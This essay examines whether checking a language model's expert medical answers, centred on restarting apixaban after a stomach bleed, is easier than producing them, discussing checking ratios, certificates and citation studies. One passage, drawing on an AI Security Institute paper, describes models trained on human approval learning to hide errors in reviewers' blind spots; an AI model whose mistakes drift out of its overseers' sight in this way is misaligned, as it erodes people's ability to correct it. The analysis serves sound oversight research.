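# Are a language model's expert answers easier to check than to produce? Medicine as the main case

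## What it means to check an expert answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, now answer questions that people used to take to a doctor, a lawyer or another specialist. The answers read well whether or not they are right, so the usual advice is to check them. People who give this advice assume that checking an answer takes less time or less knowledge than working it out. That is sometimes true, depending largely on the question, who is checking, and how sure that person needs to be.

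### A patient, a bleed and a blood thinner

An 82-year-old patient with atrial fibrillation and weak kidneys recently had a stomach bleed while taking a blood thinner, and the hospital stopped the drug. Someone asks a model whether the doctors should restart a blood thinner and, if so, which one, at what dose and when. The model gives a fluent answer, with a list of references, that the doctors should restart treatment about ten days after the bleeding has stopped, using apixaban at a reduced dose.

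Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets blood pool in the heart and clot. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Jad Allah, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Resumption of Direct Oral Anticoagulants After Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Atrial Fibrillation*, put the risk of stroke at close to five times that of people with a normal rhythm, and these strokes tend to be more disabling than others. Blood thinners, or anticoagulants, make clots less likely but bleeding harder to stop. The longer a patient stays off the drug after a stomach bleed, the longer the stroke risk goes untreated, but taking it raises the risk of another bleed. Weak kidneys add to the bleeding risk because they clear the drug slowly, so an ordinary dose can act like a large one.

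The drug options are warfarin and four newer drugs: apixaban, rivaroxaban, edoxaban and dabigatran. In one pooled analysis that Jad Allah and colleagues reviewed, rivaroxaban was the only newer drug with a clearly higher risk of a second bleed, about two-thirds above that of patients who did not restart an anticoagulant.

Whether to restart and when to restart are separate decisions, and the evidence on whether to restart is much better. *Early antithrombotic restart after gastrointestinal bleeding tied to fewer vascular events*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, reports that 7% of patients who restarted an anticoagulant bled again within a year, compared with 5% of those who stayed off it. Major vascular events, including strokes, were less common among those who restarted (6% against 13%), as were deaths (15% against 26%). Nearly all of this evidence comes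 from observing patients whose doctors had already decided whether to restart the drug, and doctors tend not to restart it in the frailest patients. Some of the gap in deaths therefore probably reflects which patients got the drug rather than the drug's effect.

There is little evidence on timing. In the ten studies that Jad Allah and colleagues reviewed, patients restarted anywhere from within a week to several months later, and no study compared a predefined early window with a late one.

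### Producing, checking and repairing

People use "checking" loosely for three different jobs.

Producing an answer means reaching one without having seen the model's. The doctor starts from the patient's records and the literature and ends with a plan.

Checking an expert answer means deciding whether it is good enough to act on. The checker can reject an answer without knowing the right one. For example, a doctor who notices that a proposed dose assumes healthy kidneys, when the patient's are not, can reject it before working out the correct dose. An answer can also be good enough without matching a specialist's exactly. If the model proposes acting on day ten and a careful specialist would have chosen day nine, the answer may well pass.

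Repairing means turning a faulty answer into one that is good enough. How much work this takes depends on the fault. Fixing a wrong dose may mean changing one number. But the model's answer might fail to mention that the patient also takes clopidogrel, a drug that stops blood platelets from clumping. In one of the reviewed studies, drugs of that type roughly tripled the risk of another bleed within 90 days. The doctor now has to decide whether the patient still needs clopidogrel, and reconsider which anticoagulant to use and when to restart it. This is almost the same work as producing an answer, except that the doctor already has a persuasive wrong answer in mind.

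Some of what people call checking includes producing an answer from scratch. A doctor who works up the whole case independently and then compares the result with the model's spends more time than if the model had never answered.

### Two ways to get a check wrong

A check can fail by accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a right one (a false rejection).

| | The model's answer is right | The model's answer is wrong |
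| --- | --- | --- |
| **The checker accepts it** | Correct acceptance: the patient gets sound treatment | False acceptance: the patient gets, say, a dose too high for weak kidneys |
| **The checker rejects it** | False rejection: the patient goes without sound treatment, or gets it late | Correct rejection: someone has to repair the answer or start again |

False rejection can also cause harm in this case. If "restart" is the right advice and a cautious doctor overrules it, the patient stays exposed to a stroke that the drug might have prevented. *Multidisciplinary Expert Guidance for the Management of Severe Bleeding on Oral Anticoagulation* reports that, even without a model involved, doctors permanently stop anticoagulants in up to half of patients after this kind of bleed. Some of those decisions will have been sound. The one-year figures above suggest that many were not, though they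 can't prove it, for the reason already given.

### Right according to what

Sorting answers into the table's right and wrong columns requires some way to tell which are right. Ground truth is evidence that settles this independently of anyone's opinion. If five doctors think a lump is harmless but a biopsy shows cancer, the doctors are wrong.

The blood-thinner question mostly lacks a check comparable to a biopsy. The patient's outcome can't show whether the advice was good, because a patient can follow excellent advice and bleed anyway, or follow bad advice and be fine. A randomised trial would be a better check because it assigns restart dates by chance, so that a difference in outcomes between the groups reflects the dates and not the doctors' reasons for choosing them. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Non-warfarin Oral AntiCoagulant Resumption After Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Atrial Fibrillation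 Patients (NOAC-GAP)* lists such a trial, run by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, as still enrolling. The trial compares an early restart with a very early one after bleeding in the upper gut. Even a clear result would hold for the average participant, who may differ from an 82-year-old with weak kidneys.

In the meantime a checker has expert opinion, which is not the same as ground truth even when the experts agree. *Oral Anticoagulant Use and Appropriateness in Elderly Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* reports how a panel of specialists voted on a series of statements. About 99% agreed that age alone should not influence the decision to give an anticoagulant, and 94% agreed that nobody can yet name the best of the newer drugs for patients with severely reduced kidney function, because the trials left such patients out. The 94% measures how many experts agree that the evidence is missing.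 If our patient's kidneys are that weak, a model that confidently names apixaban may match what many specialists would prescribe, but there is still no ground truth to support its answer.

Experts don't agree on when to restart anticoagulants after a bleed. *A practical guide on how to handle patients with bleeding events* notes that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy advised restarting between 7 and 15 days after a moderate or worse bleed, but adds that no randomised data exist on the question. The 2023 American heart guideline makes no recommendation on timing. The pooled analysis in AGA's report favours restarting within seven days for many patients, yet its first author, Yihang Liu, told AGA that the findings are not strong enough to justify a fixed rule. Jad Allah and colleagues cite a computer simulation that put the best time to restart apixaban at about a month after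 the bleed.

So the model's "about ten days" is correct by the European advice, a little late by the pooled analysis and much too early by the simulation. A checker who looks it up in one of these sources learns only whether the answer matches that source.

### The checking ratio

The checking ratio puts a number on how much easier checking is. It is the time or cost of checking an answer to a stated reliability, divided by the time or cost of producing an answer that is equally reliable:

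checking ratio at reliability *r* = cost of checking to *r* ÷ cost of producing to *r*

A ratio of 0.25 means that checking an answer takes a quarter of the effort of producing it. At 1, checking saves no effort, and above 1, the person would have done better to answer without the model.

The *r* matters because a glance never takes long. Suppose a model answers 100 questions like this one and gets 85 right. A doctor who accepts all 100 without reading them spends no time checking, and 85% of the accepted answers are right. If 85% is good enough, the checking ratio is zero and checking looks effortless.

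If 95% of the accepted answers must be right, and the doctor accepts all 85 right ones, no more than four of the 15 wrong ones can slip through, so the doctor has to catch at least 11. At 99%, the doctor has to catch all 15. The first few faults may be obvious, such as a drug the patient is allergic to, but the last few will probably come to light only when someone opens the cited trials and finds that they excluded patients with bad kidneys. A ratio measured at 85% therefore can't be used to predict the ratio at 99%. Producing an answer also takes more work as the standard rises, so the ratio could move either way.

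A usable standard for checking has to limit both the wrong answers a doctor accepts and the right answers the doctor rejects. For instance, it might require that at most one in 20 accepted answers is wrong and that at most one in ten right answers is rejected. If the standard limited only wrong answers accepted, a doctor could meet it by rejecting everything, which takes no time.

Questions without ground truth pose a further problem. If nobody knows the best restart date, nobody can say how often a checker judges restart dates correctly. We can only measure how often the checker agrees with a panel of experts, so a ratio based on that applies to reaching agreement with the panel, not to being correct.

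### Who is checking

The ratio also depends on who is checking. The patient, a general doctor, or a specialist such as a cardiologist might check the answer about the blood thinner.

The specialist has seen many such cases and already knows most of what is relevant. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the specialist takes ten minutes to produce an answer and six to check one. The ratio is 0.6, and the model saves four minutes. A general doctor might need 90 minutes with guidelines and papers to produce an equally reliable answer, but only 30 to follow up the model's references and compare them with the patient's records, a ratio of 0.33. The general doctor has the lower ratio but spends five times as long checking. A low ratio means that the model saves a person a lot of work compared with doing without it, but it doesn't mean that the person is better at checking.

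If the required reliability is higher, the general doctor may be unable to check the answer. Some faults are visible only to someone who knows what a good answer would have included, and another hour of reading may not supply that knowledge. The general doctor can then neither check nor produce an answer to the required reliability, so the effort of checking can't be reported as a ratio to the effort of producing.

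Few patients could produce a reliable answer to a medical question, however long they spent on it. If they could still check one, they would benefit greatly, because they would have specialist advice that they couldn't get on their own. But telling patients to check the answer doesn't help them if they have no way of doing so.

### How many people ask

Doctors have taken up these tools quickly. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, published in October 2026, covers 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners and their use of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. The service had 355 monthly active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians sent it 270 million queries over that period. Just over half concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management,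 like the blood-thinner question. Diagnosis made up 13.9%. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, pointed out that physicians often use AI in areas where they lack specific expertise. A cardiologist or surgeon who does this is in much the same position as the general doctor above.

Surveys give a more mixed picture of how much physicians use AI. The American Medical Association (AMA) questioned 1,692 physicians at the start of 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. It found that 72% used at least one AI tool in their work. Its headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a higher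 figure from Doximity, a network for doctors, with 74% of physicians using AI every day. That is hard to reconcile with the AMA's 72% for any use in practice, unless Doximity counted other kinds of use or reached doctors who were keener on AI.

Patients also ask AI about their health. In a poll that ended in early March, the American health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, and that 19% of all adults had used it to understand or compare treatments for a physical problem. Of those who had asked about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. In a May poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults use AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

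The May poll also asked people how confident they were that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, though KFF did not test whether they could. 56% of all adults were at least somewhat confident, as were 69% of those who use AI for health every month.

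## Why checking can be easier than producing, and when it is not

Finding two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product alone is practically impossible, but anyone given the primes can multiply them and confirm in a split second that they are right. The checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the primes. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses this example against the common assumption that checking an answer means retracing the steps that led to it.

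### Certificates

Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. They put a type of yes-or-no question in a class called NP if every true "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of extra material that lets a computer confirm the "yes" quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length of the certificate and the number of checking steps grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. Writing *x* for the question, *c* for the certificate and *V* for the checking procedure, the requirement is:

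the answer to *x* is "yes" exactly when some short *c* makes *V*(*x*, *c*) accept

"Exactly when" means that every true "yes" has a certificate and no false "yes" does, however cleverly someone tries to make one.

A filled-in grid can serve as a certificate that a sudoku has a solution. The checker confirms that the printed digits are unchanged and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once. That is 27 groups of nine cells, or 243 cell checks. A puzzle with 30 printed digits has 51 empty cells, and there are about 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> ways to fill them. Solvers use shortcuts instead of trying them all, but solving still takes much longer than checking. On a 25-by-25 grid, the checker needs only 1,875 cell checks, while solving can become enormously harder.

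The filled-in sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, but not that it has only one, as a properly made sudoku should. Confirming that requires ruling out every other way of filling in the grid, which no example grid can do. The definition of NP guarantees a short certificate when the answer to "Is there a solution?" is yes, but not when the answer to "Is there another?" is no.

### A certificate for the blood-thinner answer

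A certificate is evidence that a wrong answer can't have. The references that came with the model's advice to restart apixaban at a reduced dose after about ten days don't meet that standard. A model could cite the European endoscopy advice to support restarting on day ten, or the computer simulation to support day 30. Both references would be genuine, but the two plans can't both be the best one for this patient.

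The model can provide something closer to a certificate for the dose. If it copies out the manufacturer's dosing rule next to the patient's age, weight and latest kidney result, a doctor can confirm in a minute or two that the dose follows the rule. This doesn't confirm that the rule suits someone who has just bled.

Nobody can write down a procedure for checking the answer as a whole. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post by the AI researcher John Wentworth, describes the same problem with buying a fridge. The buyer wants the fridge that is best by their own long-term values but can't state those values precisely enough to test a fridge against them. Even a purported proof that one fridge is best wouldn't help, because the buyer couldn't tell whether its assumptions about their values were correct. Similarly, the right plan for our patient depends partly on whether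 they fear a disabling stroke more than another bleed.

### Tasks that are easier, about as hard, or harder to check

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, sorts tasks by how the work of checking compares with the work of solving.

| Checking compared with producing | Wei's examples | What the checker has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much easier | A sudoku; a large website; a question whose answer is buried somewhere in hundreds of web pages | Test the finished product |
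| About equal | The sum of two 900-digit numbers; some data-processing programs | Go through the same steps again |
| Harder | The factual claims in an essay; the health benefits of a new diet | Gather evidence that the writer never gathered |

*LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) adds two examples to the middle row: translating a paragraph, and pulling one number out of a particular table in each of a million PDF files. Translation is a doubtful example, since a bilingual reader can reject a bad translation at the first wrong sentence, although accepting a good one means reading all of it. Much of the work with the PDFs is finding the table. If the model gives the page number with each figure, the checker can skip the search, so the effort of checking depends partly on how the model presents its answer.

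The checking ratio compares checking an answer with producing an *equally reliable* one. By that measure, Wei's diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", has a ratio of about 1. Finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years, and someone who wanted to recommend it with good reason would need the same years of evidence. Anyone can propose the diet in seconds, and a restart date for a blood thinner is just as quick to propose. The diet seems harder to check than to produce when a careful check is compared with a careless proposal, but people often face that comparison when a fluent answer takes no effort to get.

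Checking an answer can still be harder than producing one, because the answer may involve things the checker doesn't know, whereas someone producing their own can stick to what they know. A doctor making a plan alone might choose a drug they prescribe every week. If the model proposes one they have never used, they have to read up on it to check the plan, including how it can go wrong.

Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition maths problem, and a good set of test cases does much the same for code. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch soccer players would confirm many answers to the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", but someone would still have to look up a player who isn't on it.

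Preparation takes time too, so the checking ratio should include it. If preparing takes time *K* and serves *n* answers, each of which then takes time *c* to check, the average time per answer is *K*/*n* + *c*. Suppose a hospital pharmacist spends 20 hours on a table of dose limits for patients with weak kidneys, and the table cuts the time to check a dose from 15 minutes to two. Over 1,000 answers, preparing the table adds 1.2 minutes to each check, for a total of 3.2 minutes. Over ten answers, it adds two hours to each, so checking the doses without the table would have been faster. Similarly, a clinical trial takes years, but thousands of doctors can then check advice against its result.

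Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", that the easier a task's answers are to verify, the easier it is to train AI on the task. In training, a model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones, so training works best when people agree on what a good answer is and can score answers quickly and accurately. The question of when to restart after a bleed meets none of these conditions. If Wei is right, models will improve fastest on questions where people can most easily catch the models' mistakes, and more slowly on questions like this one.

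### Is checking easier in general?

Jan Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that "evaluation is easier than generation" across many domains. Leike was then working at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and hoped that people could leave much of the research to AI and concentrate on evaluating it. Leike points out that most computer scientists believe NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, contains many problems that no fast method can solve. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and employers spend far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it.

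Leike's most detailed example is a large AI conference, NeurIPS. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and four reviewers spend about three hours each on judging it. Reviewing therefore takes about 1% as long as writing, which would make checking much easier than producing if the reviews were reliable. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. That is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Committees that agree about a paper could also both be wrong. Leike accepts that the example shows only that judging what gets into NeurIPS is easier than writing it, and doesn't show whether the papers advance science.

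Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is really yours. Food supplements often lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim, but testing them takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers can only take them and see how they feel. A patient who follows a model's medical advice is often in the same position.

In an earlier post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth objects to the general claim. People get the intuition from problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to verify. Wentworth argues that these problems show only that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is trivial, because a single line that prints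 a word and stops will do. But no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Several commenters thought this compared two different jobs, since the writer can choose an easy program while the checker has to cope with every possible one. One compared the writer's job to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall, which anyone can do by making a twelve-inch pile. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments, but the checker can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, a checker who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

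This works less well in medicine. A doctor can ask the model for a clearer explanation or a more familiar drug, but the patient's condition, such as poor kidney function, stays the same. If the case is borderline, even the best answer will look doubtful, so a doctor who rejects every doubtful answer will reject some right ones.

Another commenter argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Someone replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either. Both points are fair, and both depend on how reliable the work has to be.

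In the later post, Wentworth traces the disagreement to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who has summed up the opposing view as "verification is easier than generation". Wentworth believes most of the goods in an ordinary house have faults that make the owner's life worse, and that buyers don't notice them because they don't know what to look for. He may well be right, but a buyer who misses the faults in a fridge still couldn't have built a better one. So checking can be far easier than producing and still be too hard for the person who has to do it.

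### Finding one fault and finding none

The main reply to Wentworth in the comments is that a checker doesn't have to find the faults alone. Telling whether a large program has a security hole is extremely hard, but confirming a particular hole is usually quite easy once someone points it out. The commenter had looked at entries to a contest for writing harmful code that appears innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly when someone showed it to them. Leike makes the same point about software bugs in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, and it is the main hope behind using a second model as a critic.

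In medicine, a possible fault is often quick to confirm once someone points it out, but only if there is something at hand to check it against. A doctor may read the blood-thinner answer twice without thinking of clopidogrel. If a colleague says "this patient is on clopidogrel", the doctor can confirm it from the medication list in seconds. The objection "apixaban is the wrong choice with kidneys this weak" is just as specific but harder to settle. Most of the specialists on the panel agreed that nobody can yet name the best drug for such patients.

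A different commenter raised what seems the more serious difficulty. Confirming a fault is easy, but before relying on an answer, a person needs to confirm that it has no faults, which is much harder. Someone can point out one fault after another, and the model can fix each one, but the person may still not know whether any remain.

One example is enough to show that an answer missed a drug interaction, but showing that it missed none requires checking every combination of the patient's drugs. If a patient takes nine drugs and the doctor adds apixaban, there are nine new pairs to check and 45 in all, not counting interactions among three drugs. An interaction database can check the pairs instantly, which is the kind of preparation Wei describes. But a clean result means only that the database contains no known interaction among the drugs entered. It doesn't cover ibuprofen that the patient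 buys at a supermarket and has never mentioned.

"No better treatment exists" is even harder to check, because nobody has a complete list of the alternatives. Five anticoagulants and four possible restart weeks already make 20 plans, without counting different doses, the option of not restarting, or a procedure that seals off the part of the heart where most of the clots form. The doctor would have to compare the model's plan with each of them, and the evidence for many of those comparisons is missing. A trial published last month might also have changed the answer. Most medical advice makes claims like this implicitly. Recommending apixaban implies that nothing in the patient's history rules it out and that no other option is clearly better.

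In practice, a doctor can only search an answer for faults until they are reassured by finding none, and how reassured they should be depends on how good the search is. Suppose that 15 of 100 answers contain a serious fault, and that a reviewer catches ten of those and never objects to a sound answer. The reviewer passes 90 answers, of which five are faulty, so a clean review reduces the chance of a fault from 15% to about 6%. If a second reviewer catches two-thirds of the remaining faults, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the second reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the first, the chance stays close to 6%, even though a second clean review makes people more confident in the answer.

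### When people misjudge in the same direction

Shared blind spots are central to the argument of *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but much of its argument applies to any expert work that people have to judge. It distinguishes crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about what counts as right, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People recognise a picture of a bus without trouble, even though it is difficult to define what makes it one. The hard cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that people tend to err in the same direction. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium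 called the aether, so asking more of them would not have exposed the mistake.

Doctors' readiness to permanently stop anticoagulants after a bleed may be a milder example, if it is as excessive as it seems. One plausible explanation is that a second bleed looks like the doctor's fault, while nobody sees the strokes that the drug prevents. If the doctors who review a model's answers share this tendency, they will tend to approve advice that is too cautious, and they will agree with one another.

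Bowkis and colleagues add that training can make this worse. When developers train a model on human approval, the model learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly those that reviewers miss. Suppose that of the 15 faulty answers above, ten have an obvious fault and five a subtle one, and the reviewer catches nine of the obvious faults and one of the subtle ones. If further training removes nine of the obvious faults and none of the subtle ones, the model is wrong six times in 100 instead of 15. But the reviewer, who spends as long as before, now catches only about two faulty answers instead of ten. About four still get through, compared with five before.

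Those figures are invented, and Bowkis and colleagues argue for the effect without measuring its strength. They acknowledge that many errors in current models' research are still relatively easy to catch. They also note that most fields eventually correct their errors of judgement, because later experiments or real-world events expose them. Medicine has that advantage over AI safety research, but exposing an error usually takes results from many patients, and these come too late to help the first of them.

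### Recognising and recalling

Checking can also be easier when it relies on recognition instead of recall. It is easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it unprompted, and psychologists have long studied recognition and recall as partly separate abilities. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a similar difference in language models. They wrote 150 facts about things that don't exist, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, so that none could have been in a model's earlier training data. They then trained eight small open models on ten differently worded sentences for each fact. During training, they tested whether a model could state the fact (what cures this disease?) and whether it could judge right and wrong proposed answers (is this the cure?).

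The models learned to judge the facts before they could state them. When the researchers continued the training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the original ones collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. The researchers also changed a fact by rewriting all its training sentences to give a new answer. The models then gave the new answer instead of the old one. But nothing in the training sentences marked the old answer as now wrong, and when asked about either answer, the models confirmed it as correct.

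Davidson and colleagues found traces of the same behaviour in leading commercial models. When asked about the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, accepted a right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the model's advantage at checking, because random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right and hardly any of the scores. The gap remained even when the model reasoned for longer.

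The usefulness of such a checker depends on how many of the proposed answers are wrong. If half are wrong, it judges 84% of all the answers correctly. If only ten in 100 are wrong, it accepts 72 of the 90 right answers and about one of the ten wrong ones. It then judges 81% correctly, less than the 90% that someone would get by accepting everything. Nearly 99% of the answers it accepts are right, but it rejects 18 right ones. Those false rejections hardly matter if the answers are basketball scores, but if they are treatments, the rejections could do more harm than the nine wrong answers the checker stopped would have done.

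A model that confirms old facts is a concern in medicine because guidelines change. When a new guideline appears, the articles that repeated the old one are seldom all corrected, so a model may have been trained on both without any indication that one replaced the other. A person who asks "is it right to restart after a week?" and gets a "yes" should therefore also ask about a month, to see whether the model says "yes" again.

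Davidson and colleagues tested models, not people, and only on single facts that needed no reasoning. Doctors may well have a similar advantage when an answer names a drug or a side effect that they know but would not have thought of. They may also think an outdated recommendation is right because it is familiar, though this study can't show how often that happens.

Recognition helps a checker least with omissions. A doctor who reads a wrong dose of apixaban may recognise that it is too high. But if the answer fails to mention clopidogrel, nothing on the page prompts the doctor to think of it, so they have to recall that such drugs matter after a bleed, just as they would when producing the answer alone.

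## The parts of a medical answer and what each takes to check

Suppose the model's answer about the blood thinner gives the reduced dose of apixaban as 2.5 mg twice a day. It adds that restarting the drug after about ten days halves the risk of death, and that a drug called andexanet alfa can reverse apixaban's effect if the patient bleeds again. The answer ends with five references.

A doctor has to check these claims in different ways. The times below are made-up figures for a general doctor who has the patient's records open.

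| Part of the answer | What the checker does | What the checker has to know | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The references exist | Searches for each title | How to search for a paper | 3 minutes |
| The references support the claims | Opens each one and finds the relevant passage | How to read a medical paper | 15 minutes |
| The facts are current | Looks for newer guidelines and safety notices | Which facts are likely to have changed | 5 minutes |
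| The dose is right | Applies the official rule to the patient's figures | Which rule applies | 3 minutes |
| The evidence applies to this patient | Compares the patient with the people studied | Which differences matter | 15 minutes |
| The conclusion follows | Weighs the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed | How large each risk is, and how far to trust the studies | 20 minutes |
| Nothing important is missing | Lists what a good answer would contain, then compares | What a good answer would contain | 30 minutes |

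The first four parts take 26 minutes to check, close to the 30 minutes the general doctor spent checking in the earlier example. All seven take 91 minutes, about as long as that doctor needed to produce an answer. So most of the time saved comes from skipping the last three parts, which require much the same knowledge as answering the question.

In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* (Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues, 2026), two experienced reviewers judged chatbots' answers to background questions from medical evidence reviews, taking roughly 10 to 60 minutes per answer. One of the answers that took longest to check, at 50 to 60 minutes, cited studies that a reviewer couldn't find. The chatbots were 2023 models, but better models don't necessarily make a reference quicker to look up. The reviewers could also compare each answer with one already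 written by human experts, which a doctor with a new question can't do.

### The dose

The dose is the cheapest part to check properly. In the US, the official rule is in the drug's label, which FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* summarises (the FDA is the American drug regulator). For atrial fibrillation, the usual dose of apixaban is 5 mg twice a day. It drops to 2.5 mg twice a day if at least two of these are true:

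- the patient is 80 or older
- the patient weighs 60 kg or less
- the patient's serum creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL or more.

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. The patient is 82, so they meet the age criterion. If their creatinine is 1.8, they meet two criteria, and the model's dose is right. If it is 1.3 and they weigh 70 kg, they meet only one, and the model's dose is half what it should be, even though old age and weak kidneys sound like good reasons to reduce it.

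The doctor also has to look at the medication list. Some drugs, such as the antifungal itraconazole, raise the level of apixaban in the blood. A patient on 5 mg who takes one of these should have the dose halved, and a patient already on 2.5 mg should avoid the combination.

None of this requires knowing why the thresholds are where they are. But the doctor does need to know which country's rule to use. The UK label, from the medicines regulator MHRA, also gives the lower dose to atrial fibrillation patients whose creatinine clearance is between 15 and 29 mL per minute. Creatinine clearance is an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter, which doctors usually calculate from age, weight, sex and creatinine. Suppose our patient is a woman who weighs 61 kg and has a creatinine of 1.48. Her clearance is:

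(140 − 82) × 61 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.48) ≈ 28 mL per minute

She therefore gets 2.5 mg under the UK label. Under the American label she meets only the age criterion, so she gets 5 mg. If the laboratory had rounded her creatinine to 1.5, she would have got 2.5 mg in both countries. A doctor can work out both doses in a few minutes, but a checker who knows only one of the labels won't realise that the other gives a different dose.

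### The references

Checking that a reference exists takes a search, and lawyers have embarrassed themselves by skipping it and filing court documents that cite cases a model made up. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked three models to answer biomedical questions and cite papers from memory. Two small models gave citations that were wrong, invented or badly formatted. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, formatted its citations properly but cited only papers from before 2018.

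The researchers then let the models answer without citations and used a search tool to attach papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to each statement. They measured citation recall, the share of statements that the attached papers together fully support, and citation precision, the share of attached papers that support at least part of the statement they are attached to.

| Model | Citation recall | Citation precision |
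| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 61% | 54% |
| UltraMedical | 52% | 62% |

Even when GPT-4o cited real papers, the papers did not fully support a fifth of its statements. The models tested are old, and the results depend as much on the search tool as on the model, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model's references support its statements. But they show why a doctor who has confirmed that a paper exists still has to check that it supports the statement.

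SourceCheckup, an automated system published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, retrieves the web pages a model cites and checks whether they support the medical statements in its answer. Wang and colleagues report that even GPT-4 with search often failed to give fully supported answers in that test. *When fluency outpaces provenance* also cites SourceCheckup as evidence that a working link doesn't guarantee support, and adds that a source can support a claim and still be wrong for the user's situation.

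Probably the most common problem is a source that supports only part of a claim. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on medical fact-checking in which the evidence only partly supported 62% of claims. For example, the model might cite a study of 948 patients, reviewed by Jad Allah and colleagues, to support its statement that restarting apixaban after ten days halves the risk of death. A doctor who opens the paper will find that patients on treatment had about half the risk of death of those off it. But fewer than half of the patients had been on any of the newer drugs, let alone apixaban, and those who restarted did so after a median of six days. Doctors also chose which patients restarted, a weakness of nearly all this evidence. Any careful reader can spot the first two problems, but spotting the third takes some training in how such studies go wrong.

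A claim may be wrong even when its reference fully supports it. Suppose the model had written that restarting doesn't raise the risk of another bleed. One pooled analysis in the review by Jad Allah and colleagues appears to support this, with odds of another bleed only 9% higher among patients who restarted. But the uncertainty range runs from 23% lower to 53% higher, so the analysis doesn't rule out a substantial increase. Another pooled analysis, which *Multidisciplinary Expert Guidance for the Management of Severe Bleeding on Oral Anticoagulation* cites, found nearly double the risk. A doctor who opens only the model's reference will find support for the claim and have no reason to look for the other analysis.

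### Facts that have gone out of date

The model's claim about andexanet alfa has an excellent reference, the April 2025 US apixaban label, which describes andexanet alfa as an available reversal agent for adults. But FDA's *Update on the Safety of Andexxa* (2025), published on 18 December that year, concluded that the risks of andexanet alfa (brand name Andexxa) outweigh its benefits, after reports of serious and sometimes fatal clots. AABB's *AstraZeneca Withdraws Factor Xa Reversal Agent From US Market* (2025) reports that the manufacturer stopped selling it in the US four days later.

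Choosing a newer source doesn't always help. The review by Jad Allah and colleagues came out in August 2026, eight months after andexanet alfa was withdrawn, but still mentions it as a way to reverse drugs like apixaban.

A search for the drug's name would reveal the problem in a minute, but the doctor has to know to search for it. An answer may contain 20 facts that a doctor has no particular reason to doubt, and spending a minute on each adds 20 minutes to the check. A haematologist would probably spot this problem immediately because they had followed the news.

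### The restart date

No label contains a rule for "about ten days", even though it looks as simple as "2.5 mg". *Re-starting anticoagulation and antiplatelets after gastrointestinal bleeding* cites studies that put the best time to restart at around 90 days, which is outside the range of a week to a month described earlier. It also cites studies in which patients who restarted within seven days had more repeat bleeds and fewer clots than those who restarted later. But in the 948-patient study, the timing didn't appear to affect the risk of another bleed.

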